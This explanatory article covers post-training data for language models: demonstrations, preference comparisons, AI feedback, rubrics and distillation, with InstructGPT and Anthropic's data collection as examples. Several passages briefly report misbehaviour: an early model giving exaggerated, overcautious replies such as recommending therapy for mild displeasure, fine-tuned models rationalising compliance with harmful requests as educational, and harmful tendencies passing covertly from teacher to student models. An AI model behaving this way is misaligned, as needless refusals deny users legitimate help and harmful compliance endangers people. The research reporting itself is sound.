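# Demonstrations, human preferences and AI feedback as training data for language models

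## The three kinds of data and the terms they share

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training is all later training, and its main purpose is to turn a program that continues text into one that answers requests. It uses three main kinds of data: worked examples for the model to imitate, people's choices between alternative responses, and automatic judgements by an AI model or another program.

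The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows what the second phase, post-training, changes by comparing how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which Meta had only pretrained, went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, answered with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

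In what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training draws out abilities that the model already gained in pretraining. He expects this view to hold for light post-training but doubts that it describes the largest current models, whose developers use far more computing power for post-training than they used to. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took about 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert says post-training has grown dramatically in scale since then.

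### Prompt, response, policy and reward

Suppose a company's legal department gives a model a draft supply agreement and asks it to mark it up as the buyer's lawyer would, striking out the clauses that hurt the buyer, adding better wording and explaining each change. The request, with the agreement attached, is the prompt. The marked-up agreement is the response, which many papers call a completion.

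The policy is the model being trained, seen as a source of responses. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. It is a probability because the model normally picks each token at random, with weighted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

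A reward is a number, $r(x, y)$, that scores a response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for changing the policy so that its average reward goes up:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the actions that earn points become more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

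With a language model the loop is much the same, though the starting point is a pretrained model that already writes fluent text, and the reward usually goes to a response as a whole. Take one round on the supply agreement. The policy produces four mark-ups, and some scoring method gives them 2, 5, 5 and 8 out of 10. The average is 5. The training step then shifts the parameters so that the tokens of the best mark-up become more probable and those of the worst less probable, while the two average ones exert no pull. In the simplest algorithms each response contributes

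$$(r(x, y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

to the update, where $b$ is a baseline such as the group's average and the gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response likelier. Developers repeat this over thousands of prompts.

This works without anyone writing a good mark-up, as long as something can score one. But the policy must sometimes produce a response that scores better than its others. If four mark-ups all score zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, gave a rule of thumb in a Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He said the ideal task is one where the model fails on a single attempt but succeeds once or twice in sixteen. If all sixteen attempts go totally wrong, he thinks the model has little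 hope of learning from the task.

The four mark-ups are also on-policy data, which means they come from the model under training or a close predecessor. A lawyer's own mark-up is not on-policy, and people's choices may or may not be. Liu and colleagues reproduce a record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences, in which a user asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. If a developer uses this record to train a third model, both answers are off-policy. The developer can see which answer was better, but the third model might never have produced either.

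On-policy data also goes out of date. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that developers typically train a scoring model on comparisons of responses from the initial policy. As reinforcement learning proceeds, the policy's responses grow less like the ones the scoring model was trained on, and its scores become less reliable.

### One request, three records

For the supply agreement, the three kinds of data might look like this.

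| Kind of data | What the record contains | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt and one finished mark-up, with a higher cap on the seller's liability, a new right to reject defective goods and a comment beside each change | The mark-up itself |
| Preference comparison | The prompt, mark-up A, mark-up B and the label "A preferred" | The choice |
| Rubric with a score | The prompt, a mark-up from the policy, and a list: raises the liability cap (4 points), adds a right to reject defective goods (3), leaves the agreed price alone (2), explains each change (1). The mark-up lacks only the right to reject, so it scores 7 | The list and its weights |

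Demonstrations are the most direct of the three kinds of data. Supervised fine-tuning makes the lawyer's mark-up more probable, token by token. Two good lawyers would rarely make identical changes, but the record doesn't identify other acceptable mark-ups or include a bad one.

Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, particularly when the aim is something like tone or politeness. But the label from a comparison records only which response the person preferred. Mark-up A may have won because it caught the liability clause or because it was tidier, and both mark-ups may be poor. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to many such choices so that it can score responses no person has compared.

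With a rubric, the lawyer writes a list of criteria instead of judging particular texts. An AI judge can then apply the rubric to a hundred mark-ups of the same agreement, including ones the policy produces later. In programming, a unit test can do the same job. If the request is for a function that sorts a list, a short program runs the function on some lists and checks that the output is in the right order.

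Foody described these three kinds of data in September 2025, in *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history* on Lenny's Podcast. He said there had historically been two kinds, supervised fine-tuning data, which pairs inputs with outputs, and RLHF data, where a model generates a few responses and a person chooses among them. He then described a general move towards reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which people define a success criterion, such as a unit test for code or a rubric in other fields, and the developer uses it to reward the model. He also gave the example of the contract request, where a lawyer can write a rubric if the model's mark-up misses key points, much as a professor writes one for a teaching assistant to grade with. He called this approach far more scalable and data-efficient.

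Foody's prediction that developers will want criteria written by experts is partly a prediction about demand for what his company, Mercor, sells. According to the Lenny's Podcast page, Mercor helps all five top AI labs hire experts to create evaluations and training data, and the host may be an investor in the companies discussed. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion and presented data and evaluation as what the company provides. The prediction could still be right. Foody sees what the labs order, as few outsiders do, so his account is probably good evidence about those orders, though weaker evidence about the data that labs produce for themselves.

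### Two meanings of RLAIF

Foody uses "AI feedback" more broadly than the research papers that established the term. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced RLAIF as a change to one part of RLHF. They showed an AI model two responses to a harmful prompt and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which was better according to a written principle. The model's answers replaced human choices about harmlessness, while people still supplied the choices about helpfulness. Lee and colleagues likewise had an off-the-shelf model pick the better of two responses. In this narrow sense, an AI model replaces the human rater, and training can otherwise proceed as in RLHF. For the supply agreement, the AI model would choose between mark-ups A and B.

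In Foody's broad sense, people define success and automation applies the definition. This covers the contract rubric as well as unit tests, where a program runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, with no AI judgement involved. Researchers usually call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that Lambert and his colleagues coined in their work on Tülu 3 in the fall of 2024. Liu and colleagues treat RLAIF and RLVR as separate extensions of RLHF, one replacing human labels with AI labels and the other replacing preferences with external checks. Foody later used the term RLVR himself in the Sequoia Capital talk, where he describes a task as a prompt plus a verifier, which may be a rubric or a unit test.

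Rubrics don't fit neatly under either of the two terms. Lambert discusses them under AI feedback because an AI judge normally does the scoring, but he traces their rise to the search for "nearly-verifiable" criteria for prompts that have no checkable answer. Human-written standards are also not unique to the broad sense. Bai and colleagues guided their AI rater with about ten human-written principles, which were general enough to apply to any harmful request, whereas the contract rubric names particular clauses of one agreement. The simplest instruction used by Lee and colleagues was even less specific. It essentially asked the AI model which response was better and let the model decide what standard to use.

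The label "RLAIF" seems to conflate who or what applies the standard with how much of the standard people wrote down. Assessing the claim that developers are moving to RLAIF requires separating the two. A developer that dropped its AI raters and trained only on unit tests would be moving towards RLAIF in Foody's sense but away from it in the sense of the 2022 and 2023 papers. For the same reason, an experiment in which AI raters do as well as human raters is little evidence about whether unit tests make good rewards.

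### Where the data can go

The names RLHF and RLAIF each join a source of data to a training method, reinforcement learning, but the source does not dictate the method. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the policy straight from a set of comparisons, making the preferred response likelier relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It also works the same way whether a person or an AI model did the choosing. UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-generated feedback, became one of the standard sources for this sort of preference training in openly published recipes. If an AI rater prefers mark-up A to mark-up B and a developer applies DPO to the pair, the feedback comes from an AI and the "RL" in RLAIF is missing. (People do sometimes use "RLHF" loosely for all training on preferences, DPO included.)

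Scores can also produce demonstrations. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses to each prompt, score them, keep the best and run supervised fine-tuning on those. Lambert's standard version uses a reward model as the scorer, but any numerical score would work. With the contract rubric, developers could generate fifty mark-ups, keep those that score 9 or more, and train on them as if a lawyer had written them. DeepSeek used rejection sampling for R1. After a long stage of reinforcement learning, it sampled from the resulting model and filtered the output into a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

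AI-made demonstrations don't require a score. Before the reinforcement learning stage, Bai and colleagues had a model criticise its own responses in light of a principle and rewrite them, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten responses. Lee and colleagues tried a form of RLAIF without comparisons, in which an AI model rates each response from 1 to 10 and the rescaled rating is the reward.

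Foody points out that developers can use the same rubric to train a model or to measure a finished one, and can use people's preference labels to test the automatic grader. To test the grader on the supply agreement, developers would ask lawyers to rank a handful of mark-ups by hand, then check whether the rubric produces the same order.

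## Demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning

Before training, developers put each demonstration, such as the supply agreement with the lawyer's finished mark-up, through a chat template. The template joins the prompt and the response into one sequence of tokens, with special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. It also adds a marker at the end of the response, and the model learns to stop by learning to produce this marker like any other token. The untuned Llama model in the example about the 2006 president had never learned to do this.

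### The loss

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the same one that developers use in pretraining, as Lambert's textbook notes. It is the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. Suppose the response is "within thirty days", each word is one token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, with a mean of 0.77. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the three losses add up to 2.30, which is −log 0.1. So lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the full response.

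The loss sum covers only the response because developers mask the prompt, whose tokens serve only as context. Lambert's *Lecture 2* explains that masking is meant to teach the model how to respond rather than how to write prompts. In a conversation with several turns, developers train either on every assistant turn or only on the last one.

SFT resembles the reinforcement learning update $(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ because both use the gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. But SFT gives every demonstration the same positive weight instead of one based on a score, and it takes $y$ from a dataset instead of sampling it from the policy. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of demonstrations follow from these two differences.

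### From hired writers to models

At first, people wrote the demonstrations, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team began with public instruction data, then got notably better results after setting aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller set from its own vendors. Each annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. One requested a poem about the first ten elements of the periodic table, then wrote it.

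The team stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. It had compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and was surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good. It concluded that it should spend more of its annotation effort on preference comparisons.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) went much further in the same direction, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. Of these, 400 were Stack Exchange answers, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the responses uniform.

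Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in Stanford's Alpaca dataset. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more data of the same sort had little effect.

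Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, a strong version of the elicitation view. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. But this kind of comparison measures which answer people like, so a well-formatted wrong answer can do well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares the LIMA data with 1,000 examples written for a particular task, such as school mathematics. For the same number of examples, the task-specific data gave much better results on the task. Yet when GPT-4o picked the better of two responses to the mathematics problems, it chose the LIMA-style model's response more often, even though that model got many of the problems wrong. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a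 style, but weaker evidence that there is nothing else to teach.

Meanwhile, models were taking over the writing of prompts and answers. In the usual recipe, developers start with good prompts, often written by people, have a strong model produce variations on them, and have the same or another strong model answer them all. Lambert says this easily yields ten times as much data and, in *Lecture 7*, dates the real change to GPT-4, because earlier models weren't reliable enough to write or check training data. Alpaca had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. Tülu 3, in 2024, had about a million prompts and between 300 and 500 million tokens (Lambert gives both figures). OpenThoughts 3, in 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

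The last step in that series added few prompts but a lot of text. An Alpaca example averages about 190 tokens and an OpenThoughts 3 example over 8,000, because the newer responses contain long worked reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Lambert thinks model-written data has largely replaced human-written data for SFT, except on tasks that are new to the models. His current examples are knowledge work in healthcare and law, so experts in those fields may still be needed to write demonstrations.

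### Distillation and rejection sampling

Distillation now usually means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the older, narrower technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token. If a lawyer's demonstration reads "the seller must", training on that demonstration treats "must" as right and every other word as equally wrong. A teacher's distribution might put 0.6 on "must" and 0.35 on "shall", so the student also learns that "shall" is a reasonable alternative.

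The two meanings are closely connected. For a teacher distribution $q$ and a student distribution $p$,

$$-\sum_z q(z)\log p(z) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the student's expected SFT loss on text drawn from the teacher. The teacher's entropy, $H(q)$, doesn't depend on the student, so training can lower the expected loss only by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $p$ is from $q$. With enough teacher text, ordinary SFT therefore also moves the student towards the teacher's full distribution, though it does so through samples.

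A teacher makes mistakes, so developers commonly filter its output by rejection sampling, keeping only the responses that pass a check or score best. Llama 2's developers drew several responses to each prompt from their largest chat model and fine-tuned it on the one their reward model scored highest. They also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on these responses, which is a form of distillation. Rejection sampling was the only optimization method they used through the fourth of five rounds of RLHF.

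A program can do the filtering when answers can be checked automatically. If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.05$, its chance of at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 56% for 16 attempts and above 99% for 128. So a model can supply demonstrations for problems that it usually fails. But a response can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer misses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that selecting for relevant and coherent steps works better than selecting for correct final answers alone.

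### The limits of imitation

A demonstration shows only one of many good responses, and SFT makes that response more likely and all the others less likely. Using more demonstrations per prompt helps, as does using soft labels from a teacher model, but neither indicates which differences between responses matter.

The Llama 2 team observed that the quality of demonstrations varies a lot between writers, and that a model fine-tuned on them learns from the poor examples as well as the good ones. The team also argued that the writing ability of the best annotators limits the model's performance, whereas people can usefully compare two texts that are better than any they could write. This limit is probably not strict, because a model that learns from many writers can combine what each does best, and rejection sampling can find responses better than the model's typical output. Still, the loss doesn't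 reward a response for being better than the demonstration.

Another limit comes from the term $y_{<t}$. During training, the model predicts each word of the lawyer's mark-up given the lawyer's earlier words. In use, it predicts each word given its own earlier words, including any mistakes, and it has not been trained to continue from those. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

A result from robotics and game-playing, which Lambert takes from Ross and colleagues (2011), shows how bad this can get. Suppose a student that is following the teacher's path makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that after one error it is lost and gets every later step wrong. An error at step $t$ of a response of length $L$ then ruins $L - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

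$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\epsilon\,(L-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon L(L+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 100$, the bound is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error stayed isolated. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound.

Lambert calls this "more of an analogy" for language models. The theorem counts a step as wrong whenever the student's action differs from the teacher's, while a language model's loss compares probabilities, and a different word is often just as good. The bound also describes a worst case in which the student never recovers from a mistake, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can go back and correct one if it has learned how. Yu and colleagues report studies in which models trained only on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, while models trained by reinforcement learning did. Other work in their survey suggests leaving some erroneous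 steps in the demonstrations so that the model learns to correct them.

### On-policy distillation

A more direct remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher grade. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response, the teacher computes how probable it would have made each token at that point, and the token's reward is

$$\log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

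where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus whatever the student has written so far. If the student wrote "seller" with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.30. A token with probability 0.25 under the student and 0.75 under the teacher earns +1.10.

The student now gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In the analysis by Ross and colleagues, this reduces error growth from $\epsilon L^2$ to $\epsilon L$. This kind of training also gives a number for every token, whereas a unit test or reward model typically gives one for a whole response.

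Sampling from the student also changes what the training rewards. SFT on a teacher's text penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so a small student has to spread its probability over all of it. Training on the student's own samples penalizes it only for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability. The student can then produce a few of the teacher's good answers and leave out the rest, which is often better for a small model but reduces variety.

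Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with these newer forms of distillation. DeepSeek and Xiaomi each trained several specialist teachers, in areas such as mathematics and code, and combined them in one student. The teacher and student must split text into the same tokens, so the method mostly works within a developer's own family of models.

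The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, addressed this for its Composer 2.5 model by using the model as its own teacher. A judge checks the model's attempts for known kinds of bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model with the hint then serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

### Does imitation generalize?

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a widely repeated slogan about SFT. Its experiments used two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "southeast" and then had to use "left" and "slightly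 right". The prompt stated the rule each time. The experiments also included visual changes, from black cards to red ones and from streets in New York to other cities.

The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained the resulting checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power for each. The scores below are percentages on the changed tasks. For the navigation rules, they measure the share of correct steps.

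| Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

SFT made the model worse in every case, and in the navigation tasks it nearly eliminated an ability the model already had. The gains from reinforcement learning were less uniform. On the card rules they were 3 to 3.5 points, but they depended on a setup in which a program reported what was wrong with the model's answer and the model could try again. With only one round of checking, the gain on the text version of the card game was about half a point.

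Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed SFT first. Without it, the base model produced rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT.

Several later papers argue that the failure lay in the demonstrations. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure with the card game and with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After SFT on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen2.5-7B model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none in which the prompt renamed the moves as numbers, letters or symbols. When the researchers asked for numbers but scored the answers by the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept using the old words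 because the instructions had never changed in training.

When each training prompt named the moves with random words, success on the renamed puzzles rose to between 84% and 92%. This did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed demonstrations with a chain of thought. With both changes, it solved 97% to 100% of the renamed puzzles and 40% of the hardest ones, compared with 55% to 76% and 10% for reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat overstates SFT's advantage, because the reinforcement learning baseline was weak in places. With a Llama model, it reached only 43% on the ordinary puzzles. On card problems with five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning on the Llama model still did better than SFT, at 37% compared with 23%.

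Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, attribute part of the problem to short training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified chains of thought. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had stayed the same or got worse at several other tasks, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, most of the other scores had recovered and surpassed the base model's. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding benchmark. Repetition mattered more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed, with eight passes over 2,500 examples beating one pass over 20,000 on nearly every test.

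The quality of the data made a large difference too. Another mathematics dataset, NuminaMath, cut the coding score to 20.4%, while chains of thought from a toy arithmetic game raised it to 43.8%. The researchers suggest that the habit of checking and backtracking carries over, though weaker models tend to copy only the wordiness. The training also made the models less safe, since they learned to justify complying with harmful requests during their reasoning, for instance by calling the requests educational. Ren and colleagues show that SFT can generalize, but their main experiments compare SFT with the base model, not with reinforcement learning, so they don't test the slogan's claim about reinforcement learning.

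Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that the usual comparison gives SFT one correct response per problem, whereas reinforcement learning generates eight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on a range of other reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one response per problem fell short of that. SFT came close when it used as many correct responses as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when they also added about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, to equal the total number that reinforcement learning had generated, perhaps because such responses often contain many correct steps.

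The source of the responses also mattered. With one response per problem, responses from the model already trained with reinforcement learning worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. At full scale, the best mixture had 90% of its responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it beat reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes data filtering as a way to narrow the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models that process images as well as text.

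These replies seem to refute the slogan as a claim about the SFT loss, since fixed prompts, short training and too few examples explain much of what Chu and colleagues saw. But they do not show that developers could skip reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations often depended on it. Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model that they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, keeping the correct ones out of sixteen attempts, and Hou and colleagues' best data came largely from such a model. The demonstrations that worked best were also close to what the student model might have written itself, which is a large part of the argument for on-policy data.

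Developers usually use both. Yu and colleagues describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the common pattern for reasoning models, and they cite a 2026 study which found that some reported improvements on this sequence came from bugs in the training software. Once the researchers corrected the bugs, the plain sequence did best. How much SFT to do first is less settled. Longer SFT can help a model that will get no further training, but some studies find that an early checkpoint is a better start for reinforcement learning.

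### What a teacher passes on

When models write the demonstrations, their faults can spread to the models trained on them. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described an extreme case, model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on the output of the last and the range of what it can produce shrinks, starting with the rarest things. If a clause appears in one contract in a thousand, a sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample has no way to recover it.

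Losing rare training material can harm a model's performance. Hou and colleagues labelled 138 methods that their models used to solve mathematics problems, and most of these methods were uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often and solved more test questions with them.

Lambert nevertheless calls collapse an outdated worry. It mostly happens when one model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that errors build up when each generation's output replaces the earlier data but stay bounded when it is added to the original human data. Feng and colleagues (2024) found that selecting the better outputs with a verifier, even an imperfect one,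 can also prevent the decline. The evidence for these precautions looks good, and it fits with how steadily models trained largely on synthetic text have improved. However, a filter that checks only for correct answers does less to protect variety.

Filtering helps less against subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that was not simply numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and over 60% of the time afterwards. A tendency to give harmful answers passed through number lists in the same way.

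The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the lists carried a statistical trace of the teacher's parameters rather than a hidden message about owls. The researchers also proved that when a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer. A developer that uses one of its models to write demonstrations for a closely related model therefore can't rely on reading the data to find out what the student will pick up. It has to test the student, and it may also want to choose a teacher from a different model family.

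## How people choose between responses in RLHF

Preference comparisons contrast better and worse responses, which demonstrations do not. To collect comparisons, a developer gathers prompts, samples two or more responses to each from its current model, and gives them to raters with written instructions. The raters choose the best response or rank the responses. The developer then checks the raters' judgments, trains on them, and repeats the process with the improved model.

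### InstructGPT, step by step

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is a useful historical example because OpenAI published many details of how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who wrote the demonstrations, ranked the model's responses and judged the finished model.

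OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and gave them a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 raters who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers say that InstructGPT learned the preferences of this group, who worked under OpenAI's instructions, rather than human values in general.

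To begin with, the raters also wrote the prompts, because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 at that point. Once an early InstructGPT model was running, most new prompts came from customers who tried it on a test page, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. The team took at most 200 prompts from each customer, removed near-duplicates and filtered out personal details. The training prompts came to:

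| Use | Written by raters | From customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human answers or rankings, because the reward model scored the responses. Nearly half of the customer prompts were requests to write something, such as a story. About 96% of all the data was in English.

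For each comparison prompt, a rater saw between four and nine responses. The rater scored each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (does it give harmful advice, for instance), and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the team dropped before training.

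A rater who ranks nine responses reads nine texts, whereas judging the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72. But pairs from one ranking overlap. If a lawyer ranks mark-up A above B and B above C, then A also beats C, so the third pair adds no information. A full ranking of nine picks out one of 362,880 possible orders, which is about as much information as 18 independent yes-or-no answers. The overlap also made the reward model overfit in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

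InstructGPT's written instructions asked raters to favor responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained what to do when these conflicted. The team told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Instructions to raters can also affect how the model answers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

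### Did the comparisons help?

In the final evaluation, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Those results combine the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a 175-billion-parameter model on demonstrations alone, which is a better baseline for measuring what the comparisons added. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time. The comparisons covered more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations, so the result doesn't compare the two kinds of data on equal budgets, but it is good evidence that comparisons can improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations.

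Many of the judges had also produced the training data, and the rest came from the same vendors. To check whether InstructGPT had overfit to their preferences, the team hired a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it was no less biased than GPT-3, and reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several standard language tests until the team mixed some ordinary pretraining back in.

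### Choosing within a conversation

OpenAI's raters often judged responses to prompts that other people had written. Anthropic had the same people write the prompts and judge the responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

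Anthropic gave much looser instructions than OpenAI. It mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, in the hope that varied data from many conversations would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set. It also selected workers by how well they wrote, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would have better judgement. (About 20 prolific workers had produced some 80% of the data when the team made its first selection.)

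To collect harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response at each turn. This showed how badly the model could behave, but it made every conversation more harmful as it went on, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to someone who kept pressing a harmful request. In an earlier phase of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the collection method, and advise others to have workers choose the better response instead.

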